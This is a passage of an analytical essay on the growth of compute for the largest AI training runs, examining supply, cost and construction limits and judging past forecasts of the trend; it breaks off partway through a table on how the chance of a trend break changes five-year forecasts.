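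Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites should follow: QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028.

If Meta used all of Hyperion for an 8-bit run from January to April 2028, it could reach about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach about 4.2 × 10²⁸ by then. A developer could make up the difference by training for longer or linking several sites, so the trend could continue under known construction plans. But those plans leave little room for delays or for sharing the site with other work.

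Single-site capacity also understates what a large company can use for one training run. Several companies have many data center campuses, and linking them is already possible, although Epoch AI says nobody has done it at the scale of the largest sites.

### Can runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips?

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, while quarterly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. The total computing power in use can temporarily grow faster than sales, as it did in 2025, when it roughly tripled. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will settle at that rate.

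Developers can get the remaining factor of two from longer runs, a larger share of the world's chips, higher utilisation or shorter number formats, but all of these have limits.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the total computing power of AI chips for at least several years. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew only about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Training runs could grow faster because they started out using a tiny share of the available computing power. Even Grok 3, which xAI trained on about 100,000 H100s, used only around 1.5% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2024.

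The leading developers still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI gives these tentative estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developers | Share of operating AI compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| The same three plus the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta | Probably under 50% |

The rest serves other AI companies, recommendation systems and many other purposes. The estimates are least certain for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how much of their compute goes to frontier models. It is also unclear how many of the chips sold in late 2025 were already running.

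Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the room for growth could disappear by supposing that the top two developers have 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Fourfold growth in a developer's total compute is still slower than the fivefold annual trend for the largest runs, so the developer would also have to devote a growing share of its chips to one run to stay on that trend.

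If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, manufacturers will have sold roughly 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. A training run that is on trend in December 2026 would occupy about 1.6 million of them for 90 days, or 3% of the total. If supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and runs don't get longer, that share has to double every year for the trend to continue.

| Leading developer's share of world compute | Share of its compute in one run | Maximum share for one run | Date when the trend reaches it |
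|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | One-third | 5% | Autumn 2027 |
| 33% | One-third | 11% | Late 2028 |
| 33% | 80% | 26% | Early 2030 |

The last row uses the 2024 study's assumptions. Setting aside 80% of a company's chips for one run looks unrealistic, because Epoch AI estimates that AI power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. The middle row is more plausible, but it still requires a developer to have more than twice OpenAI's share of world compute.

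Switching entirely from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would delay each date by a year, because it would halve the number of chips needed. Lengthening runs from three months to the limit of about nine months would add another 1.6 years. Developers can make each of these changes only once. Even with some delay from both changes, growth in the largest runs would have to fall towards growth in supply by around 2030.

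### Construction time

Growth could also slow because larger projects have longer lead times, Epoch AI's term for the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. In the past, developers could rent enough chips almost immediately. They now have to wait for data centres and power plants to be built, and still larger projects would require new chip factories.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
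|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million – $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by about four and a half years as investment increases tenfold four times, from $30 million to $300 billion. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

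Longer lead times would slow growth only if investors were unwilling to commit money far enough in advance. They would probably fund one expansion, wait to see whether the resulting models earned enough, and only then pay for the next. As each round takes longer, evidence about returns arrives later and investment grows more slowly.

When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

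The direction of the effect is more convincing than the date, because the five-year delay is difficult to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases. If the first added one year and the second two more, the total delay would be under three years, which would put the date at about 2033. Epoch AI explains only that the delays accumulate. Its closing caveats also give the increase for each factor of ten as eight months instead of a year.

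The argument applies to a developer's total stock of compute. Epoch AI says individual runs could still keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. The slowdown would therefore appear in total compute before it appeared in the largest runs.

A slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Meta's Hyperion data center also looks likely to open in January 2028, earlier than the late 2029 or 2030 opening assumed in the lead-time argument.

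Companies are also building several very large sites at once instead of waiting for results from one before starting the next. This is good evidence against a strict wait-and-see process, at least while investors are optimistic. But Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre still takes about two years to build, so a developer that wants one at the end of 2028 has to commit to it in 2026.

### Money

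Construction plans depend on whether companies can pay for them. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same pace.

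Even the present growth in chip supply is too expensive to continue for long without a large increase in revenue. If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as the year before, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). From $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach about $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's gross world product.

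Hardware costs for the largest run would rise faster still. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the capacity of about 700,000 H100s when Epoch AI put its capital cost at $35 billion, which is $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents needed for the on-trend run of December 2026 would cost $80 billion. If runs stay at 90 days and price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, the hardware for the December 2028 run would cost $900 billion. Using 8-bit numbers could halve that cost, and the developer could later use the same chips for other work, but it would still have to finance the cluster.

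Nesov argues on similar grounds that growth driven by rising budgets will end between 2027 and 2029. He estimates that the computing speed of the largest training systems rises about 3.55-fold a year and their cost rises 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system that costs about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one that costs $140 billion in 2028 and another that costs $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 one improbable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

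Once budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov takes to be 1.4-fold a year. He expects training systems to become about 2,000 times as fast from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

Forum members replied that this exaggerates the slowdown, because Nvidia's profit margins could shrink when demand weakens, giving buyers more computing power for the same money. Nesov answered that eliminating the margins would save at most 60% of a system's cost, a one-time gain worth less than three years of growth at the slower rate. Another participant estimated later growth from chip production instead of budgets. If production grew 1.3-fold a year and chips improved 1.2-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year, slightly faster than Nesov's forecast but far below fivefold.

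The case against an early end is that revenue has grown even faster than spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that it was approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI also argued that AI able to replace much of human labour could justify trillions of dollars of investment, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.

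Events since Nesov's post make the earliest part of his range less likely. Hyperion would cost about $185 billion at New Carlisle's cost per H100-equivalent, or closer to $90 billion if price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year until it opens. At either cost, Meta is already building something close in scale to the system that Nesov considered borderline for 2028.

Revenue could therefore support fast growth through 2028, but the evidence that it could do so for longer is much weaker. Anthropic's growth rate in early 2026 cannot last for several years, and revenue has to pay for serving customers as well as for new data centres. The $60 trillion figure is the value of all human work, not what AI companies are likely to earn by 2030. If AI does not become productive enough to speed up the whole economy, companies will have to slow their spending growth before spending reaches the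 amounts calculated above.

Compute would keep growing after that point. With constant budgets, developers would still buy about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If spending rose by 20% a year, purchases of computing power would grow about 1.8-fold annually. The largest run could grow faster than those purchases for a while by using a larger share of the chips, so growth might take several years to fall from fivefold to less than twofold a year.

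## How well have extrapolations of the trend done?

Extrapolating growth of four- to fivefold a year has predicted the largest training runs well over one to three years, provided that the extrapolation started from a typical record-holder. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time failed almost at once. Several forecasters recognised early that it could not last, mostly because of the cost, but none of them predicted the growth rate that followed. In 2022, other forecasters underestimated growth, expecting spending on the largest runs to stay near that year's level.

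### Three extrapolations to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each calculation below multiplies an earlier model's training compute by the growth that a trend implies up to that month.

The pre-2010 trend, starting from AlexNet 125.5 months earlier:

4.7 × 10¹⁷ × 2^(125.5/21.3) ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ × 59 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

OpenAI's trend, starting from AlphaGo Zero 64.9 months earlier, at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP on OpenAI's count:

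1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(64.9/3.4) ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ × 560,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Growth of fourfold or fivefold a year, starting from GPT-3 2.8 years earlier:

3.1 × 10²³ × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

3.1 × 10²³ × 5^2.8 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The pre-2010 trend underestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 700,000, and OpenAI's trend overestimates it by a factor of about 4,000. The two extrapolations from GPT-3 are within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate for GPT-4. Such a close match is partly luck, because that estimate is so uncertain, but even a 31-fold error in it would not explain how far off the other two extrapolations are.

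These calculations differ in starting point and growth rate. Combining every starting point with every rate shows how much each factor contributes to the error. The table gives the predicted compute for March 2023, in FLOP.

| Starting point | Doubling every 21.3 months | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year | Doubling every 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.3 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁸ |
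| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁸ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

Because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, extrapolating from it to GPT-4 gives a result 14 to 45 times too high even at fourfold or fivefold growth a year. Using the 3.4-month doubling time instead multiplies that error by another 90 to 300. The wrong growth rate therefore caused more of the error than the wrong starting point, and its share grows with time. Extrapolating the 3.4-month trend from GPT-3, which came less than three years before GPT-4, gives a result only about 15 times too high.

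### Was the successful rate a real forecast?

Epoch AI's extrapolation from GPT-3 to GPT-4 matched a result that was already known. Epoch published it in 2024, using a growth rate fitted to data that included GPT-4. The same method gave 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had much less data. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9-fold for frontier models (5.9 to 8.0). Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4's training compute falls between these two estimates, but they differ by almost a factor of nine.

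Extrapolations of the frontier rate get worse over time, though that rate would have seemed the natural choice for predicting the largest run. They put training compute about 3.5 times too high for GPT-4 and 12 times too high for Grok 4 in July 2025. Extrapolating the slower rate for notable models gives a figure about four times too low for Grok 4. Epoch AI described both rates as reasonably consistent with the largest models of 2023. That is fair for a forecast three years ahead, but it would not have helped anyone choose between the rates.

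There has been one real test since. In a 2024 article, Epoch AI recommended fourfold to fivefold annual growth as the baseline, before accounting for bottlenecks. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model in that analysis, this gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast was right, but it had been public for little more than a year. A longer test isn't possible because later models lack compute estimates.

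### How long did people expect OpenAI's trend to last?

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI wrote that growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. Its reasons included new AI chips and the possibility of combining methods of parallel training, which would multiply their gains. OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, but thought that limit was distant because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

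Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more definite. He told a US House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years on proven hardware. That would have required compute to grow more than tenfold a year. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, it grew about 2.5-fold a year by OpenAI's count.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could pay for such growth. Compute was rising tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If each tenfold rise takes *τ* years, the time until cost reaches a ceiling is

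$$T = \tau \,\log_{10}\frac{\text{ceiling}}{\text{present cost}}$$

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He put the most a company could spend at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He thought the US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project.

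| Who pays | Ceiling | Time until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A large company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years |
| The US government, with computing 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8–10 years |

The last row allows for specialised chips that improve far faster than the usual trend. (Carey's notes contain a small slip, using the years per tenfold rise in compute as if it were the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting it brings the company range down to 3.5 to 4.2 years.)

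These dates depend little on the dollar figures. A ceiling ten times as high would extend the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. The $10 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero may be much too high, since Cottier and colleagues later put the cost of its final run at about $600,000. But starting from that amount would delay the end of the trend by less than two years.

Carey presented his dates as upper limits and warned that the trend could stop sooner, which it did. If it had continued, the largest known run would have cost a company about $20 billion by 2023. Cottier's team estimated the hardware costs for GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, less than 1% of that.

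In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each increase had achieved less than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He therefore expected AI progress to slow "pretty soon", with AI at a disappointing level when it did. He compared AI with drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially without speeding up drug discovery. People usually treat such a pattern as bad news, and Garfinkel saw no obvious reason to treat AI differently.

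Garfinkel was right that compute growth would slow, but the disappointing progress did not follow, partly because algorithms improved quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an influential AI forecast, cites estimates that compute has grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together they multiply effective compute by 10.7 a year, almost as fast as raw compute alone grew on OpenAI's trend.

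*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, updated Carey's calculation and estimated that companies could stay on the trend for about two and a half more years. It estimated that an on-trend run in late 2019 would need about 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $700 million, which Google could afford. No known run came close. The post had noted that growth might already have fallen below the trend, because AI projects would have to take money from a company's other research and managers might resist. It had no data on newer models to check this.

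### Forecasts of spending on the largest run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast spending directly in a report on when AI might transform the economy. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, counting unpublished models. In a passage Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she reasoned that companies such as Google had the money, and that excitement about deep learning was strong enough for several of them to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little.

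For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay in 2040 to train a transformative model. The largest technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion and could perhaps borrow half of that. After allowing for experiments, she estimated roughly $100 billion for the final run, which implied that spending would double about every two years. In her forecast, spending would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP and then grow only as fast as that economy.

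Cotra's short-term forecasts were too high. She thought it quite likely that some run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that Cotra expected unpublished models to cost two to eight times as much as published ones, so an unknown run might have reached $20 million. But Epoch AI believes OpenAI trained even GPT-4, in 2022, for $40 million to $50 million, less than the $80 million Cotra had forecast for the end of 2021.

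The forecast for 2025 was much better. With the same assumptions as in the GPT-4.5 estimate, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million H100-hours ≈ $0.5–1.0 billion

In 2022, a fall in technology shares led Cotra to think a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely. Hadshar's guess of $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative and central forecasts, was also close.

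A correct forecast of spending doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of compute. In 2022 Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would have bought more than seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. At the rental prices above, a dollar bought only about 0.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for the most cost-effective chip, which is close to Cotra's figure, so the size of her error depends on how cost is measured. Astral Codex Ten judged her close on both spending and price, and criticised her mainly for underestimating algorithmic progress. She had also ignored the growing length of training runs.

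#### Forecasters who expected spending to stall

In a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022, about 30 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, predicted the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. Their median forecast was $35 million, and their high estimate was $70 million. OpenAI probably spent more than $35 million on GPT-4 in 2022, and by the end of 2024 it had spent an estimated $130 million or more on GPT-4.5.

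They made this mistake because they reasoned that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, growth seemed to be slowing, and companies were cutting costs. One team cited an article from AI Impacts, the site that had published Carey's essay, to argue that fast growth could not last. Many multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those with higher forecasts started from company budgets or the costs of earlier megaprojects and assumed training costs would rise quickly towards those amounts.

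The superforecasters mistook a pause in the published record for the new trend and expected spending to reach its financial limit far too soon. Carey's argument applied to costs that rose tenfold every year or so, and Carey assumed a company could spend $20 billion. The argument was therefore no reason to expect spending to stop at tens of millions of dollars.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 was only $100 million, and their high estimate was $250 million. Grok 4's estimated cost in 2025 was already at least twice their high estimate. In their defence, the superforecasters had to answer before ChatGPT's release and before OpenAI had said anything substantial about GPT-4. But one reader of Hadshar's assessment noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing.

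### Extending the old trend until it became absurd

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked when the 3.4-month trend would become impossible. They started from the price of Google's TPUs, at which one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. The on-trend run for the end of 2021 needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, or roughly $450 million. They then compared the rising cost with some of the most expensive scientific projects in history:

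| Comparison | Cost | Date when the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, at today's share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

If the price of computing halved every two years, the last date would move by only 11 months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps had already broken.

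They gave two other reasons. The first was the supply of chips. By their generous estimate, data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, but by the end of 2025 a model that kept to the trend would have needed every such chip in the world for three years. The second was that splitting a model across processors was getting harder. A single copy of the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model took up 280 GPUs.

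Lohn and Musser were right about the break, although it had already happened. They thought the old trend had more or less held until GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on their line. GPT-3 is five- or sixfold below their line but almost 300-fold below one drawn through AlphaGo Zero. Extending their line to March 2023 gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 80 times too high for GPT-4. A line with the same slope drawn through AlphaGo Zero, the largest outlier, is 4,000 times too high, so starting from a fitted line removes most of the error.

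They came much closer with a separate estimate for GPT-4. They assumed a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and used OpenAI's scaling laws to calculate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than twice Epoch AI's later estimate. The match was partly luck, because they were guessing the size of an unannounced model.

Their wider conclusion has held up less well. They expected a partial move away from ever-larger models towards better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to emphasise researchers' skills more than computing power. They also expected compute to keep growing, but gave no rate, and the largest runs have since grown fast enough to keep computing power central to AI development.

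### When would growth return to Moore's law?

Later in 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months instead of 3.5. At this slower rate, developers could afford the trend for much longer:

| Scenario | Time for computing to become ten times cheaper | Extra time from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts until about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Very little | 2030 | 75% |
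| Middle | 7 years | 3 years | 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 2040 | 5% |

Carey's starting cost of $10 million and government ceiling of $200 billion reproduce all three dates to within a few months. In the bearish scenario, compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.08. Cost therefore grows by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year and takes 8.3 years to rise 20,000-fold. At OpenAI's growth rate, the same increase would take about four and a half years, so the dates depend far more on the assumed growth rate than on the exact ceiling.

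Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths in which growth slowed gradually towards Moore's law. The median projection for the largest run of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. At the start of that year, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵, within the range. By July, Grok 4 had reached six times the median and more than three times the upper limit.

The error came partly from a starting point that was too low. PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, appeared in April 2022, too late for the dataset behind the projection. Fourfold annual growth from PaLM would have given about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, roughly three times the median projection. The rest of the error arose because the largest runs grew faster than that, about fivefold a year from PaLM to Grok 4. The projection's range was too narrow to allow for either problem.

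Epoch AI called these figures projections and said it did not expect them to be especially good predictions. The dates for the return to Moore's law cannot be tested yet. Epoch AI's later *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used a similar ceiling of 1% of US GDP, or $233 billion, and estimated that costs had grown about 3.1-fold a year up to July 2022. At that rate, costs would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to the ceiling around the end of 2030, close to the bearish date and to more recent estimates of when money will run short.

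### Who foresaw the slowdown, and were their reasons right?

Well before Lyzhov showed in 2021 that the largest runs had fallen far below OpenAI's trend, Carey and Garfinkel had both written that the trend was unsustainable. *On AI and Compute* went further, suggesting in 2019 that it might already have ended. Lohn and Musser reached their conclusion after the slowdown had begun, but supported it with separate arguments about chips, engineering and cost.

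Cost was a sound reason to rule out the trend continuing for long. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, a national project could do a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on chips like the H100 by spending $244 billion a year for three years, which would match the Apollo programme's peak share of the US economy. Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero gives a run about two-thirds that size by March 2023.

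But the cost ceiling does not explain why the trend ended when it did. Carey's spending limit for a company was 2,000 times his estimate of AlphaGo Zero's cost, so developers stopped increasing compute tenfold a year long before they reached it. *On AI and Compute* described a reluctance to shift research budgets, which fits the timing better. So does the difficulty of training one model on many chips, but no one has established the cause.

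Carey also based his company ceiling on the research budgets of his time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, two and a half times his limit. That figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, so it does not mean that any single run has passed the limit, but it shows that a company's capacity to spend can grow considerably while a slower trend continues.

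## How should a forecaster use a trend that has broken before?

A forecaster who extends the trend in training compute has to choose how many years of data to fit and judge how likely the growth rate is to change again. The choice of data matters most just after a break. For forecasts of five years or more, the chance of another break usually matters more, and it also affects forecasts of AI capabilities.

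### How much of the past to use

Data from before a break pull the fitted slope towards the old growth rate. Leaving them out removes this bias, but a line fitted to only a few recent models can be far off by chance. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that the usual advice, to fit only the data after the break, is often a mistake when the aim is to minimise the average squared error of a forecast.

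A forecaster should use more of the older data when the break is small, when little time has passed since it, or when the series has become noisier. If the break is large or the older data are much noisier, fitting only the newer data is better.

For training compute, this is a strong argument against using data from before 2010. The break was large, there are hundreds of estimates after it, and the earlier estimates are less accurate. If the 19 older and 98 newer models in Sevilla's sample were evenly spaced within each period, one line fitted to all of them would rise by about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling every 14 months. Over the next five years, a forecast with that slope would predict about 90 times less growth than the post-2010 trend.

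Suppose instead that growth in the largest runs fell only two years ago, from fivefold to threefold a year. Five large models appear each year, and they typically differ from the trend line by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. The table shows the error in the estimated slope, in orders of magnitude per year, for windows of different lengths.

| Years of data | Models | Bias | Random error | Combined error |
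|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The random error in the fitted slope is 0.3 × √12 ÷ (*L*√*n*) for *n* models over *L* years. The bias depends on *u*, the share of the window that comes after the break, because a fitted line gives the new slope a weight of 3*u*² − 2*u*³. The combined error is √(random error² + bias²).

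The three-year window, which includes one year of data from before the break, gives the best result in this example. Over five years, its combined error compounds to a factor of about 3.4, compared with about 6.6 for the two-year window and 8.7 for the eight-year window. The benefit of including older data soon shrinks, though, and four years after the break one extra year reduces the combined error only from 0.06 to 0.05.

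In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the date or size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying several windows on past data and choosing the one that would have forecast best, or averaging the forecasts from all of them. They expect a single window to work well when a break is large and clear, and averaging to work better for small breaks.

The largest training runs grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, 4.2-fold a year after the slowdown around 2018, and fivefold a year since 2020. These estimates cover different periods and also come from slightly different samples. If continued for five years, these rates would produce growth of about 4,200-fold, 1,300-fold and 3,100-fold. Averaging those three results on a logarithmic scale gives about 2,600-fold.

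So five-year forecasts based on any two reasonable windows since 2010 differ by at most a factor of about three. But Pesaran and Timmermann's method assumes that no further break occurs before the date being forecast. For a five-year forecast of training compute, that assumption is much riskier than the choice of window.

### How often do trends break?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most extensive attempt to count breaks in technological trends. It examined 38 trends, such as the heights of buildings, the lengths of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and calculated how many years early each new record came compared with the previous trend. It called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. A jump was "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the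 new record departed from it.

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it studied (32%). On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. AI Impacts chose these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the figures are loose upper limits for technological trends in general.

This rate does not apply directly to training compute, because the break around 2010 changed the slope without an obvious jump in level. Even AlexNet's win at ImageNet did not count as a ten-year jump in image-recognition accuracy. So a count of jumps can miss changes in slope, which matter most here.

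The study found several changes of slope. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year before a British jet broke it in 1956 and by 129 mph a year afterwards. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, observed that a jump is often just the start of a new growth rate. In Egypt, for example, the Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids built within about a century.

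The 38 trends give no reason to think that one break makes another more likely, though the sample is tiny. Sixteen of them had at least one robust jump, and four of those had more than one. If every trend had the same chance of a jump and jumps occurred independently, one would expect a quarter of the 16 to have another, which is the share observed. Repeats were much more common when less clear jumps were included, but many of those may be due to poorly measured trends.

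The cost of computing is a closer comparison. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared devices from manual calculation to modern computers by the cost of performing standard tasks. A Chow test put the most likely break in 1944, but the data could not distinguish that year from the years around it. Before 1945, performance per dollar rose by less than 1% a year in the fitted trend. Over the next decade, it rose by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

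Nordhaus also found a significant acceleration from 1985. Annual growth in performance per dollar rose from about 1.2-fold in the preceding decade to 2.1-fold. He could not establish when or why progress had slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, even with decades of hindsight.

Later researchers found another slowdown but disagreed on its date. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reported slower progress over the preceding six to eight years, which puts the change around 2007 to 2009. It measured chips by their theoretical peak speed and by a benchmark score. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) took account of cloud computing and new types of chip, and found that the decline in cost did not slow until the mid-2010s.

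The changes around 1944, 1985 and the mid-2010s make three breaks in about 170 years, or two in the roughly 80 years after the first. That is a rate of about 2% to 3% a year. Training compute has had one clear break and one probable slowdown since 1952, a rate of just under 3% a year. But because that estimate rests on only two events, its 90% interval runs from about 0.5% to 8.5% a year.

A base rate like this is a starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing else about the trend. It cannot give the direction, size or date of the next break. It also averages over long periods when nothing threatened the trend, but the cost of today's largest runs cannot keep growing at the present rate for much longer than a few years. The chance of a slowdown around 2030 should therefore be far above 3% a year.

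The trend in ship size depended on what someone was willing to pay for. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to Grace, it apparently never had full cargo holds, and it lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. One unusually ambitious project can put a record far ahead of what is commercially worthwhile.

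### How a possible break changes a five-year forecast

Suppose that the largest run grows fivefold a year until a break, then twofold a year. Twofold growth is roughly what developers could sustain if their budgets rose slowly and chips kept improving. To keep the arithmetic simple, a break can happen only at the start of a year, and growth doesn't recover afterwards. Five-year growth then has six possible values:

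| Start of slower growth | Growth over five years |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 32-fold |
| Year 2 | 80-fold |
| Year 3 | 200-fold |
| Year 4 | 500-fold |
| Year 5 | 1,250-fold |
| No break | 3,125-fold |

If the chance of a break is *p* each year, the probability that it comes in year *k* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1). Weighting the six outcomes by their probabilities gives these forecasts:

| Yearly chance of a break | Chance within five years | 10th percentile | Median | Average on a log scale |
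|---|---|---|---|---|
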